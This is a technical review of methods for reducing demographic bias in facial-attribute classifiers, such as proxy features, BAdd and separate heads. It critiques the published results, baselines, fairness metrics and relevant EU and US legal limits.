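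Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of blond women and 50% of blond men, and the blond people in the test data are half women and half men. When they are grouped by reported gender, the rates are 79% and 61%, so a true gap of 40 points looks like 18. Mozannar and colleagues derive a correction from the known error rate of the reported labels. Here it means dividing the measured gap by 0.46, which also magnifies sampling error. The same researchers prove that if a classifier ignores the reported label at prediction, exact equality between the reported groups implies exact equality between the true ones.

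The proof fails for a classifier that uses the reported label. In the example, the classifier could predict "blond" 9.2 points more often for blond people who report being men and 9.2 points less often for those who report being women. Both reported groups would then have a rate of 70%, but the true rates would be 86% for women and 54% for men. An audit based on reported labels would miss this gap of almost 32 points. This is a strong reason to prefer methods that need no label at prediction, unless the designer accounts for the error rate in the adjustment, as Mozannar and colleagues do in the last step of their algorithm.

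Random errors in the training labels cause a separate problem for proxy features. In the linear model, suppose the encoder reads every face correctly but 27% of the labels are wrong. Given the face, the proxy adds no information about hair colour, so putting all the weight on the face (u = 1, v = 0) minimizes the loss. Replacing the proxy with the average then changes nothing.

BAdd can get its vectors from an attribute network trained on another dataset, as Sarridis and colleagues did for UTKFace, so the images for the target task need no group labels. But the attribute network's mistakes are not random. If it often misclassifies the gender of older women, the encoder can still lower its loss by learning gender from their faces, and some bias would remain for these women. Mozannar and colleagues' correction and proof do not apply here, because they assume that errors are independent of the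 image and the outcome. The race labels in the gated-adapter experiments have the same weakness, because a statistical model inferred them from each tweet's dialect.

### Using only other attributes

Majumdar and colleagues start with an ordinary network that predicts the target, such as "big nose", and measure how much its accuracy differs between the two values of every other labelled attribute except gender and age. They pick the attribute with the largest difference and, in one version, a second attribute that is statistically independent of the first. Training treats each combination of target and chosen attribute values as a separate class, drawing encodings of the same class together and pushing encodings of different classes apart. A new head then learns to predict the target from these encodings. The method relies on the chosen attributes being correlated with the protected one.

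On LFWA, a collection of 13,233 face photographs, accuracy for "big nose" rose from 77.4% to 82.8% with one chosen attribute, and the accuracy gap between men and women fell from 2.7 points to 1.1. Training the same way with gender labels gave 83.1% accuracy and a gap of 0.7 points. On CelebA, accuracy for neckties rose from 93.0% to 96.3% and the gap fell from 18.0 points to 9.2, compared with 96.6% and 8.6 points using gender labels.

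The ordinary networks in these comparisons were weak. On LFWA, the one for "bangs" predicted "no" for every photograph. The counts for the new method imply an equalized-odds gap of 4.2 points and a balanced accuracy of 85%, up from 50%. The improvement came mainly from the network learning the task, which it had failed to do with ordinary training. Something similar probably happened with neckties, because a competing method and the ordinary network have exactly the same accuracy in every group, as they would if both always predicted "no".

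The chosen attributes also varied widely in how much they revealed about gender. For sideburns, the first attribute had a correlation of 0.79 with gender on a scale from 0 to 1, so it was almost a gender label itself. For grey hair the correlation was only 0.11, yet the gender difference in accuracy still fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points, so most of that improvement presumably has another cause. A designer without group labels could not tell these cases apart or measure the remaining gap. Majumdar and colleagues used the gender and age labels for that purpose in their evaluation.

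### Legal limits

Article 10(5) of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk AI systems process special categories of personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. EU data protection law counts ethnicity as a special category, but not gender or age.

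The deletion rule suits methods that use labels only in training, but it is hard to reconcile with a control that needs a person's ethnicity at every prediction. The article also does not itself authorise treating groups differently in the decision. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving the permission to a new Article 4a and extending it to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. Lawmakers can change the proposal before adopting it, so a provider in December 2026 should work from the current consolidated text rather than the 2024 version.

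In the United States, the rules depend on the type of decision. For employment tests, section 703(l) of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which Congress added in 1991, forbids adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A proxy feature with any γ other than 0 would adjust such a test's scores by group. The section does not mention attribute labels used only in training, and their status is less clear.

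The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending on grounds that include race, sex and age. Its implementing regulation generally bars lenders from asking applicants about race or sex, so a lender may lack even the labels that the training-only methods require. Mozannar and colleagues point out that credit card companies must nevertheless show that their decisions do not discriminate. Age is a partial exception, because a statistically sound credit-scoring system may use it as long as being elderly does not count against an applicant.

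## The effect on accuracy

Zhang and colleagues present proxy features as a way to make a classifier fairer without reducing its accuracy. Their method raised accuracy on balanced test data. On test data with the same skew as the training set, accuracy hardly changed for CelebA, and the UTKFace figures imply a loss of about three points. Which result matters depends on whether the data will still be skewed when the classifier is in use.

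### Accidental skews and real differences

Suppose that the training data has equal numbers of women and men, and that 90% of the women and 10% of the men are blond. A photograph of a man shows hair that is three times as likely on a blond person as on anyone else. A classifier that uses gender estimates the odds of "blond" at 3 × 1/9, or 1 to 3, and predicts "not blond". A classifier that does not use gender estimates them at 3 to 1 and predicts "blond".

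If the skew is a sampling accident, and half of the men are blond where the classifier will be used, "blond" is correct for 75% of such photographs. If 10% of the men there are blond, it is correct for 25%. Ignoring gender therefore raises accuracy on these photographs by 50 percentage points in the first case and lowers it by 50 in the second.

No training method can avoid the second loss while ignoring gender, because the loss comes from the missing information. Adversarial removal can add a further loss by damaging the parts of the encoding that describe hair. Proxy features can prevent only this further loss.

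The UTKFace experiments belong to the first case, since Zhang and colleagues created the skew themselves. CelebA is harder to place because its proportions of hair colours may be typical of celebrity photographs, but a classifier trained on it could be used on other photographs with quite different proportions.

Wick, Panda and Tristan, in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), call the accidental kind of skew selection bias and distinguish it from label bias, where the recorded labels depend on the protected attribute, like the employer's one-point deduction in the hiring example. Because unbiased labels are rarely available, they simulated them. On a version of COMPAS, they generated true labels that were independent of the protected attribute, corrupted some of them, and trained classifiers with increasing pressure towards statistical parity. The fairer classifiers were less accurate when measured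 against the corrupted labels but more accurate when measured against the true ones.

Part of this result follows from the simulation's assumption that the groups do not really differ. The assumption alone did not guarantee the gain in accuracy, because a classifier that guesses at random also satisfies statistical parity. Wick and colleagues concede that enforcing fairness could reduce accuracy where the groups do differ.

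*ABCFair* (2024) reports the same pattern on SchoolPerformance, a dataset with both biased and unbiased labels. Fairness and accuracy conflicted on the biased labels but improved together on the unbiased ones. The methods with the best trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones, so ranking methods by same-distribution accuracy can lead to choosing the wrong one.

Label bias and selection bias also need different remedies. *How to be fair?* (2024), which re-examines these experiments, explains that label bias leaves people's features and groups unchanged, so a classifier's statistical parity gap is the same on biased and unbiased data. Selection bias changes who is in the data, so a classifier that satisfies parity on the training set may violate it elsewhere. Wick and colleagues therefore measured the gap on a large unlabelled dataset without the selection bias. Their penalty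 was the squared difference between the two groups' average predicted probabilities.

Proxy features suit selection bias that changes only how many photographs each class and group contains, because the Bayesian argument for them assumes this kind of bias. Wrong labels break that assumption, and balanced accuracy does not reveal the problem because resampling leaves the labels unchanged.

### Average results on CelebA

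In 2023, Zhang and colleagues averaged their results over four CelebA tasks. They predicted attractiveness and blond hair with gender as the protected attribute, and big noses and pale skin with age as the protected attribute. FSCL, in the table below, is a contrastive method that draws together the encodings of images from the same class but different groups.

| Training | Same-distribution accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Equalized-odds gap |
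|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.01% | 79.74% | 24.72 points |
| Adversarial removal | 83.51% | 79.45% | 13.90 points |
| Separate heads | 85.63% | 83.26% | 11.48 points |
| FSCL | 84.78% | 81.92% | 6.18 points |
| Active proxies | 85.86% | 85.23% | 4.19 points |

Compared with ordinary training, active proxies raised accuracy by 5.5 points on balanced data and lowered it by 0.15 points on data like the training set. The 0.15-point drop may be noise, since each score is an average of three runs and the attractiveness scores alone have margins of 0.1 to 0.2 points. Adversarial removal lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on data like the training set and did not raise it on balanced data, although it nearly halved the gap. These figures support the claim that proxies reduce accuracy less than removal does.

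Blond hair accounts for 60% of the average gain in balanced accuracy, but as discussed earlier, its figures may come from a subset of CelebA with a much stronger skew. Without blond hair, the average gain is 2.9 points.

The lead over separate heads is also smaller, at 2.0 points of balanced accuracy and 0.2 points of same-distribution accuracy. Zhang and colleagues did not test oversampling, which beat separate heads on CelebA in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

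The small loss of accuracy on test data from the same distribution as the training data is plausible for CelebA, where gender mostly affects predictions on borderline photographs. The intervention feature probably also limits the loss, because the classifier still predicts rare classes rarely. A stronger skew would make the attribute more informative, so ignoring it would reduce accuracy more.

### Ethnicity on UTKFace

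The UTKFace experiment predicted gender, with ethnicity as the protected attribute, and had a stronger skew of 90% in training. The last column of the table gives the estimated accuracy on test data with the same skew. This estimate is the balanced accuracy plus 0.4 times the gap, based on the earlier formula for the two scores and its assumptions.

| Training | Balanced accuracy | Equalized-odds gap | Estimated accuracy at a 90% skew |
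|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.53% | 15.70 points | 94.8% |
| Adversarial removal | 74.15% | 27.94 points | 85.3% |
| Separate heads | 89.81% | 1.62 points | 90.5% |
| Active proxies | 91.10% | 0.96 points | 91.5% |

Active proxies are 2.6 points more accurate than ordinary training on balanced data, but by this estimate they would be 3.3 points less accurate on data as skewed as the training set. The two methods would be equally accurate if about 67% of the test examples followed the skew. Above that, ordinary training would make fewer mistakes overall but many more on bias-conflicting faces.

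The 2023 paper reports a second accuracy figure for UTKFace, 88.78% with ordinary training and 91.06% with active proxies. It labels this "Bias Accuracy", as it does for CelebA, but the UTKFace figure comes from the original, fairly balanced test set. The figure therefore does not measure how much accuracy the method loses when the skew persists in the test data.

The 2022 paper by Zhang and colleagues also tests the reverse task, predicting ethnicity with gender as the protected attribute. Ordinary training gave a balanced accuracy of 84.98% and a gap of 24.14 points. Adversarial removal gave 69.89% and 36.35 points, and active proxies gave 90.34% and 0.99 points.

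Some averages in that paper do not match its individual results. It gives the average of ordinary training's two gaps as 18.42 points instead of 19.92, and the average of adversarial removal's two accuracies as 71.50% instead of 72.02%. These errors do not affect the comparison above, which uses the individual results.

### How well the baselines were tuned

On UTKFace, adversarial removal widened the gap between groups by 12 points, although it is meant to narrow it, and reduced balanced accuracy by 14 points. Adversarial training also increased bias on CIFAR-10S, but with tuned settings it reduced accuracy by less than five points, even though the skew was stronger. The much larger accuracy loss on UTKFace suggests that training went wrong there.

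Zhang and colleagues trained every baseline with the same optimiser (Adam), batch size (128) and learning rate (0.001), and describe no separate tuning for each method. This particularly disadvantages adversarial removal, which is sensitive to its settings. When they used it to hide both gender and age on the attractiveness task, balanced accuracy fell from 77.62% to 64.21%, and the gender gap rose from 11.56 points to 48.28.

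The ordinary training baseline may also have been weak. *Distributionally Generative Augmentation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification* also predicted gender on UTKFace with a 90% skew by ethnicity. Its ordinary network reached 91.4% on a balanced test set, slightly above the 91.10% for active proxies, and the largest difference between the groups' rates was 12.2 points. The experiments differ, since this one trained on 10,000 images and divided people into white and non-white. But if the baseline were nearly three points higher, active proxies would lose their whole advantage in balanced accuracy, though they would still have a smaller gap between the groups' rates.

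Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, tuned the optimiser, learning rate and other settings separately for each method on each of seven image datasets, which took over 10,000 hours on A100 graphics processors. Most bias-reduction methods did not significantly outperform a well-tuned ordinary network. The optimiser and its learning rate clearly affected both accuracy and group differences, and the best choice varied by dataset. For example, a plain gradient method (SGD) suited CelebA, while Adam suited a collection of skin photographs. Giving every method the same settings, as Zhang and colleagues did, can therefore distort a comparison.

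In this benchmark, a tuned adversarial method called LAFTR predicted gender on UTKFace with 93.17% accuracy, compared with 92.75% for ordinary training and 91.68% for separate heads. Zhang and colleagues report the opposite order for adversarial removal and separate heads. But Tan and colleagues added no skew to the data, so ethnicity was a much weaker clue to gender and hiding it conflicted less with the task. Their result shows that adversarial removal need not ruin accuracy on UTKFace, but not how a tuned version would perform at a 90% skew.

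Tan and colleagues also question the use of artificial skews. Many methods improved both accuracy and fairness on Waterbirds, a dataset that links bird species to backgrounds, but few did so on data about people. They suspect that artificial correlations are easier to remove than real differences between social groups. The same concern applies to the constructed skew in UTKFace and the coloured digits of Biased-MNIST.

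Tuning does not always change the conclusions. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tried 25 combinations of settings for each training-time fairness method on tabular data, and the trade-offs changed only slightly. But it kept the fairness constraints and their limits fixed, and neural networks for images have training choices that simpler tabular methods lack.

The choice of summary measure can also change how methods rank. In Sakata and Fukuchi's comparison on UTKFace, FairBiNN had the best hypervolume. They also report an inverted hypervolume, which increases when some settings produce poor combinations of accuracy and group gap, so lower is better. FairBiNN scored 0.258 on this measure and their own method scored 0.101. FairBiNN could reach better individual results, but an operator who chose the wrong setting would do worse with it than with Sakata and Fukuchi's method.

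Developers can guard against favouring their own method. *DISCO* (2025), whose baselines include adversarial learning, searched a wider range of settings for most competing methods than for its own. Zhang and colleagues describe no similar precaution.

An independent test with tuned baselines would settle much of this, but the recent benchmarks omit active proxies. The benchmark by Tan and colleagues includes separate heads and adversarial removal. In *VB-Mitigator*, Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2025) provide a common framework for 12 methods, including separate heads, bias-balanced loss and their own BAdd. Wang, Sun and colleagues compared their group vectors with Shortcut Debiasing, but they were proposing a competing method. The CelebA and UTKFace figures for active proxies therefore still come from experiments by the method's developers.

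### Levelling down

A method can also narrow a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping anyone else, which critics call levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) traces this to how designers use group criteria. A criterion usually requires the groups' rates to be equal without specifying the level, so choosing the most accurate classifier that satisfies it can mean lowering one group's rate to match the other's. The paper adds that enforcing a group criterion need not always have this result.

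*Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which this happens even though half of each group is qualified. Qualified people average 4 on an exam in both groups, but unqualified people average 1 in the disadvantaged group and 0 in the advantaged group. Scores have a standard deviation of 1 around each average. The exam therefore separates qualified from unqualified people less well in the disadvantaged group. The error rates below follow from these distributions.

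| Cut-off: disadvantaged / advantaged | Qualified people rejected: disadvantaged / advantaged | Unqualified people accepted: disadvantaged / advantaged |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 / 2 | 6.7% / 2.3% | 6.7% / 2.3% |
| 2.5 / 2.5 | 6.7% / 6.7% | 6.7% / 0.6% |
| 2 / 2 | 2.3% / 2.3% | 15.9% / 2.3% |

The first row shows the most accurate rule for each group. The second gives qualified people the same chance of acceptance in both groups by rejecting more of them in the advantaged group. That group's overall error rises from 2.3% to 3.7%, and nobody in the disadvantaged group benefits. The third helps qualified people in the disadvantaged group, but that group's overall error rises from 6.7% to 9.1%.

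Dutta and colleagues use an approximation to the best achievable error rate to prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable when one group's classes are harder to tell apart. Since half of each group is qualified, the loss appears in balanced accuracy too. Balancing the test data removes differences in base rates but not differences in how informative the features are.

They also prove that there is always some ideal distribution on which the fair rule is the most accurate. In the example, if unqualified people in the disadvantaged group averaged 0 instead of 1, the third row's cut-off of 2 would be best for both groups. This result is limited because it does not show that the ideal distribution describes anyone's real ability. Better data are a more practical solution. If a second test, with independent errors, gave qualified members of the disadvantaged group an average of 2 and unqualified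 members an average of 1, combining the two tests would reduce the group's lowest possible error from 6.7% to 5.7%.

Active proxies do not require equal rates, so nothing in their training objective directly rewards levelling down. Their average results also show large gains for the examples that ordinary training served badly. If the examples that follow the skew do better in every task, the balanced accuracies and gaps imply these rates of correct predictions:

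| Data and training | Examples that follow the skew | Bias-conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ordinary | 92.1% | 67.4% |
| CelebA, adversarial removal | 86.4% | 72.5% |
| CelebA, active proxies | 87.3% | 83.1% |
| UTKFace, ordinary | 96.4% | 80.7% |
| UTKFace, adversarial removal | 88.1% | 60.2% |
| UTKFace, active proxies | 91.6% | 90.6% |

On CelebA, active proxies lowered accuracy by 4.8 points on examples that follow the skew and raised it by 15.8 points on those that conflict with it. Adversarial removal lowered accuracy by 5.7 points on the first kind and raised it by 5.1 points on the second. On UTKFace, adversarial removal lowered accuracy on both kinds. The losses from active proxies do not all fall on one group. In the hair task, for example, accuracy falls for blond women and non-blond men, whose gender had helped the classifier label them correctly, and rises for blond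 men and non-blond women.

Methods that penalise group differences directly are more prone to levelling down. Tan and colleagues tested one called GapReg, and on five of the seven datasets the selected model was less accurate for both groups than an ordinarily trained model. For recognising wavy hair in CelebA, GapReg raised the equalized-odds score from 81.9 to 93.9 (higher is better), but accuracy fell from 90.5% to 89.1% for the better-served gender and from 83.8% to 83.2% for the other. RandAugment, which randomly distorts the training images and uses no group labels, was the only method they counted as improving accuracy for both groups on all seven datasets.

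## Results across protected attributes and prediction tasks

The average gaps for active proxies cover tasks where the method worked very well and tasks where it barely helped. Its success depended a lot on the protected attribute, and age was harder to neutralise than gender.

### Gender and age on CelebA

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues tested three CelebA tasks, each with gender and then age as the protected attribute. The table gives the equalized-odds gaps in points.

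| Task | Attribute | Ordinary training | Adversarial removal | Separate heads | Active proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness | Gender | 26.24 | 11.56 | 23.01 | 7.33 |
| Blond hair | Gender | 40.82 | 33.44 | 7.76 | 4.97 |
| Big nose | Gender | 23.93 | 15.96 | 15.89 | 2.56 |
| Attractiveness | Age | 20.52 | 10.48 | 17.17 | 14.31 |
| Blond hair | Age | 4.05 | 3.74 | 4.66 | 3.62 |
| Big nose | Age | 18.49 | 7.12 | 10.64 | 5.56 |

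For gender, active proxies removed between 72% and 89% of the gap. For age, they removed 70% of the gap in the nose task but only 30% in the attractiveness task. The hair task had almost no age gap to begin with.

For predicting attractiveness with age as the protected attribute, adversarial removal left a smaller gap than active proxies at nearly the same balanced accuracy (77.7% against 77.6%). Its average gap across the three age tasks was also slightly smaller, at 7.1 points against 7.8. Active proxies were 1.6 points more accurate on average, but all of that lead came from the nose task.

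The age results show that the method's effectiveness depends on the protected attribute, contrary to a claim in both papers, though the claim may hold for gender and ethnicity. On UTKFace, active proxies nearly closed the gap both when predicting gender with ethnicity as the protected attribute and when the two were swapped. The 2022 paper concludes that the method works regardless of which attribute is predicted and which is protected. The 2023 paper also describes the method's effectiveness as independent of the protected attribute.

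The evidence for the claim looks stronger in 2023 partly because Zhang and colleagues changed the set of tasks. They dropped attractiveness with age, blond hair with age and big nose with gender, and added pale skin with age. The dropped tasks include both the best and the worst result, so the omissions did not only favor the method. But if the 2023 average had included attractiveness with age at its earlier value, it would have been 6.2 points instead of 4.2. On pale skin, active proxies reduced the gap from 14.07 points to 1.23. The contrastive method FSCL reduced it to 1.18, a negligible difference, but its balanced accuracy was 1.6 points lower.

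Some figures also changed between the papers. With gender as the protected attribute, the reported gap for active proxies on attractiveness fell from 7.33 points to 5.18, while the figures for ordinary training, adversarial removal and separate heads stayed the same. The results of another method, RNF, on attractiveness and blond hair are swapped, so one of the tables must have them in the wrong columns.

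Age may be harder to control because it is continuous, while CelebA's label only separates "young" from "not young". Suppose the log-odds of being labelled attractive fall by 0.5 with every decade of age. A network that estimates age from the face can fit this exactly, and a two-valued proxy adds nothing because it cannot distinguish a person of 25 from one of 35. The network then learns to use the face rather than the proxy, so neutralising the proxy does not remove the effect of age. UTKFace records age in years, so this explanation could be tested there with a proxy that varies with each person's exact age.

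### Gender and age together

Zhang and colleagues also tried to neutralise gender and age together in the attractiveness task. Each photograph got two proxy features, one per attribute, and the version with separate heads had four heads. In each cell of the table, the first figure comes from handling one attribute at a time and the second from handling both together. The first accuracy figure is the average of the gender run and the age run.

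| Training | Balanced accuracy | Gender gap | Age gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.15% | 26.24 points | 20.52 points |
| Adversarial removal | 77.62% / 64.21% | 11.56 / 48.28 | 10.48 / 7.98 |
| Separate heads | 77.61% / 77.41% | 23.01 / 24.48 | 17.17 / 17.59 |
| Active proxies | 78.63% / 77.84% | 7.33 / 3.73 | 14.31 / 14.57 |

With active proxies, adding a second proxy lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, narrowed the gender gap further, and barely changed the age gap. Adversarial removal had the smallest age gap in the table, but its low accuracy and large gender gap again suggest that its settings were unsuitable.

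Separate gaps for gender and age can hide differences between groups defined by both attributes. If a classifier is right for 90% of young men and older women but only 70% of older men and young women, its average accuracy is 80% for each gender and each age group, so both gaps are zero. Zhang and colleagues do not report results for these four groups.

Majumdar and colleagues' method uses other attributes in place of group labels. Averaged over all the CelebA tasks, their measure of the difference in accuracy across the four gender-and-age groups fell from 8.4 points to 7.0. On LFWA, it fell from 8.6 to 6.3. The improvements are modest, and most of the difference remained.

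### The strength of the skew

Zhang and colleagues varied the conditional probability linking gender to ethnicity in UTKFace from 0.3 to 0.9. The accuracy and gap of active proxies stayed nearly constant, and their lead in accuracy over ordinary training, the only other method tested here, grew with the skew.

There is no skew when half of the people in each ethnic group are men, and a value of 0.3 is a mild skew in the opposite direction. Active proxies beat ordinary training throughout the range, even near the middle, where there is little or no skew to remove. Part of the lead there may therefore reflect a poorly tuned baseline.

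The broadest evidence on skew comes from the CelebA experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which separate heads improved the results for 24 of the 34 attributes. The size of the improvement correlated with skew (0.709), defined as the share of an attribute's positive training photographs that show the more common gender. Results improved for every attribute with a skew above 80%. Wang and colleagues explain the failures at milder skews by the smaller amount of data for each head.

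A correlation of 0.709 means that skew accounts for about half of the variation in the improvements. The CelebA gaps in the table above follow the same pattern. About 94% of the blond people in CelebA's training photographs are women, and separate heads cut the gender gap for blond hair by 81%. Only about 77% of the people labelled attractive are women, and separate heads cut the gap for that label by 12%.

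Wang and colleagues excluded the most extreme cases (five o'clock shadow, goatees, moustaches, sideburns and neckties) because each had at least one combination of gender and label with no images for evaluation. CelebA therefore cannot be used to test whether a classifier would recognise a goatee on a woman.

On CIFAR-10S, where they could choose the skew, separate heads beat ordinary training at every level they tried, and by more at higher levels.

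### BAdd on faces

BAdd, which adds an attribute network's output to the encoding during training, was also less effective for age than for race. *BAdd* reports results for recognising gender on UTKFace when 90% of the training photographs follow a skew by race or age. FLAC, in the table below, is the same developers' earlier method, which reduces the information the encoding shares with an attribute network.

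| Attribute | Training | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy on bias-conflicting faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Ordinary | 87.4% | 79.1% |
| Race | Bias-balanced and contrastive | 91.0% | 89.2% |
| Race | FLAC | 92.0% | 92.2% |
| Race | BAdd | 92.2% | 93.3% |
| Age | Ordinary | 72.3% | 46.5% |
| Age | Bias-balanced and contrastive | 79.1% | 71.7% |
| Age | FLAC | 80.6% | 71.6% |
| Age | BAdd | 80.3% | 73.6% |

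When the training data was skewed by age, ordinary training did worse than guessing on the bias-conflicting faces, and BAdd raised accuracy on them by 27 points. If balanced accuracy is the average over both kinds of faces, BAdd was right for 87% of the faces that follow the age skew, still 13 points more than for the bias-conflicting ones. BAdd's lead over FLAC on age is within the margin of error. For race, BAdd was about two points more accurate on the bias-conflicting faces than on those that follow the skew, a slight overcorrection.

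The developers then used the full CelebA dataset without adding a skew. The task was again to recognise gender, and the attributes to neutralise were lipstick and heavy make-up. Gender, usually the protected attribute, is the target in this test, and make-up is not a protected attribute in the sense used here. To choose the two attributes, the developers trained an ordinary gender classifier and checked seven candidates. On photographs that go against an attribute's usual link with gender, such as men wearing make-up or women without it, the classifier's accuracy was 98.5% for smiling but only 91.1% for lipstick and 86.7% for heavy make-up.

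Training with both attribute vectors raised these two figures to 95.1% and 92.7%. Balanced accuracy also rose, from 95.2% to 96.5% for lipstick and from 93.0% to 95.3% for make-up.

A competing method's ranking on digits can carry over poorly to faces. The contrastive method FairKL almost matched BAdd on digits with one linked colour, but on CelebA it scored 74.7% on the photographs that go against the lipstick pattern, 16 points below ordinary training. It also scored well below BAdd on digits with two linked colours at a 99% skew, at 42.0% against 69.5%.

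Neither the BAdd paper nor Zhang and colleagues' 2023 paper compares BAdd with active proxies. The closest match is on digits with coloured backgrounds. In the 2023 paper, active proxies scored 96.4% and ordinary training scored 90.6%. In the BAdd paper, BAdd scored 98.1% at a 99% skew and ordinary training scored 90.8%. The baselines are close, so if the skews were the same, BAdd has a small lead.

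BAdd also improved accuracy when the attribute was texture. On Corrupted-CIFAR10, which links each of ten kinds of object to a type of image distortion, it used vectors made from the distortion labels instead of an attribute network. At a 95% skew, accuracy rose from 39.4% to 59.5%. At a 99.5% skew, it rose from 23.1% to 35.7%, so most test images were still misclassified.

### When accuracy and bias amplification disagree

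Dwivedi and colleagues extended BAdd into a two-stage method, GMBM. They repeated the make-up experiment and added a measure of bias amplification. They report the following results on the photographs that go against the usual pattern.

| Training | Lipstick | Heavy make-up | Scaled bias amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 84.7% | 0.37 |
| BAdd | 93.0% | 91.0% | 1.39 |
| GMBM | 94.5% | 92.0% | 0.35 |

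By accuracy, BAdd is a clear improvement on ordinary training. By amplification, it is almost four times worse.

For each category m, such as people wearing lipstick, scaled bias amplification compares the share of them that the classifier predicts to be in group g, such as women, with the actual share:

SBA = (1 / (|G| |M|)) Σ ω_m | predicted share − actual share |

The sum covers all groups and categories, |G| and |M| are the numbers of groups and categories, and the weight ω_m is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of test images in the category. Because the difference is absolute, the score rises when a classifier either exaggerates or understates the link between lipstick and women. Wang and colleagues use a signed version and count the negative score of separate heads as a success, but with an absolute version that score would be worse than the score of ordinary training.

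Accuracy and amplification can rise together. Suppose, for example, that 980 women and 20 men in the test photographs wear lipstick.

| Classifier | Women recognised | Men recognised | Average of the two rates | Predicted share of women | Difference from 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 980 of 980 | 10 of 20 | 75% | 99.0% | 1.0 point |
| Second | 940 of 980 | 18 of 20 | 93% | 94.2% | 3.8 points |

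The second classifier is much fairer to men who wear lipstick, but it misclassifies 40 women as men, and its amplification is almost four times that of the first.

BAdd may have overcorrected in this way, but the published figures are not enough to confirm it. They imply that its accuracy on photographs that follow the usual pattern rose by about a percentage point for lipstick and fell by half a point for make-up. Any overcorrection would therefore have to be concentrated in particular combinations, and Dwivedi and colleagues do not report results for each combination.

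The score of 1.39 was probably calculated from percentages, because the printed formula cannot give a result above 1 with shares between 0 and 1. Lipstick and heavy make-up each occur more than 20,000 times in 30% of CelebA, the size of the test split. Their weights are therefore at most about 0.007, and even a difference of 100 percentage points in either category would add only 0.7 to the score. On this scale, a score of 1.39 requires large differences in much rarer categories, such as people with heavy make-up but no lipstick.

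Results on COCO show how much rare combinations can affect amplification scores. The task was to recognise gender in everyday photographs where sports equipment or kitchen objects are linked to it. On MABA, an older amplification measure, BAdd scored worse than ordinary training (9.46 against 8.55). When Dwivedi and colleagues excluded combinations with too few training examples, BAdd's score fell to 3.53, while ordinary training's barely changed, at 8.53. Scaled amplification also favoured BAdd on COCO (0.15 against 0.84) and on the digits, so CelebA is the exception.

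Another flaw in MABA is that it compares predictions on the test set with labels in the training set, which led Dwivedi and colleagues to propose the scaled version. If the training data are skewed and the test data are balanced, accurate predictions have to differ from the training labels. On the two-colour digits at a 99% skew, GMBM was 74.6% accurate and ordinary training 25.5%, but GMBM's MABA score was worse, 26.7 against 14.5.

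GMBM's lead over BAdd on faces is also uncertain. The BAdd paper had reported 95.1% and 92.7% for the photographs that go against the pattern, slightly above GMBM's 94.5% and 92.0%. The two papers may have used different test splits, but they give identical figures for four other methods.

Majumdar and colleagues introduced a different measure, Overall Performance Equality, to detect classifiers that give everyone the same answer. It simplifies to the difference between the groups' error rates. Their "bangs" classifier, which gave everyone the same answer, scored 10.7 points only because 25% of the women and 14% of the men in the test photographs had bangs, and it would again have scored zero if those shares had been equal.

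### Fixes that strengthen another shortcut

A proxy for gender can account for only the part of the skew that is due to gender. If age or make-up also predicts the label, the encoder can still lower the task loss by using it. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found that many existing remedies reduced a network's reliance on one shortcut while increasing its reliance on another.

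Many training photographs of cartons in ImageNet, a standard image collection, have a watermark in Chinese characters. When Li and colleagues added a similar watermark to test images, an ordinary ResNet-50 became 40 points more accurate on cartons and 27 points less accurate overall. A network trained on restyled images, which should reduce reliance on texture, gained 52 points on cartons but lost only 17 overall. It therefore appears to rely on the watermark more than the ordinary network when judged by carton accuracy, but less when judged by overall accuracy.

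They also built UrbanCars, in which a network has to tell city cars from country cars. Both the background and a nearby object match the type of car in 95% of the training images, independently of each other. Both cues are therefore misleading in only 0.25% of the images. *BAdd* reports these results, where a drop is measured from accuracy on data with the training skew:

| Method | Accuracy at the training skew | Drop: background misleads | Drop: object misleads | Drop: both mislead |
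|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | 91.6% | 10.9 points | 3.6 points | 16.4 points |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 2.1 points | 2.7 points | 5.9 points |
| BAdd | 91.0% | 4.3 points | 1.6 points | 3.9 points |

Sagawa and colleagues' GroupDRO minimises the worst group's error. Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, alters each known cue in the training images. BAdd reduced reliance on each cue without increasing reliance on the other, and its accuracy dropped the least when both cues were misleading. But it started from a lower accuracy, and with both cues misleading it reached 87.1%, compared with 90.8% for Last Layer Ensemble. Ranking the methods by drop alone would therefore favour the less accurate one. Last Layer Ensemble does, however, need extra processing, such as cutting objects out of their backgrounds.

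Zhang and colleagues do not report how neutralising gender alone changed the age gap, or how neutralising age alone changed the gender gap, so their results do not show whether proxies have this side effect.

### Comparisons under a common protocol

*VB-Mitigator*, a framework of 12 methods by Sarridis and colleagues, offers a more uniform comparison, though its developers also created BAdd. The CelebA task was to predict blond hair, on a subset with a 90% skew by gender. Each cell gives the worst group's accuracy and the average accuracy across groups.

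| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate heads | 84.9% / 91.2% | 91.6% / 94.1% | 86.1% / 88.9% |
| Bias-balanced loss | 85.7% / 91.2% | 93.2% / 95.1% | 66.2% / 84.5% |
| BAdd | 89.0% / 91.5% | 94.0% / 94.4% | 84.6% / 88.4% |
| MAVias | 84.9% / 90.6% | 95.9% / 96.3% | 80.8% / 87.1% |
| GroupDRO | 48.9% / 80.8% | 66.4% / 82.8% | 20.0% / 57.8% |
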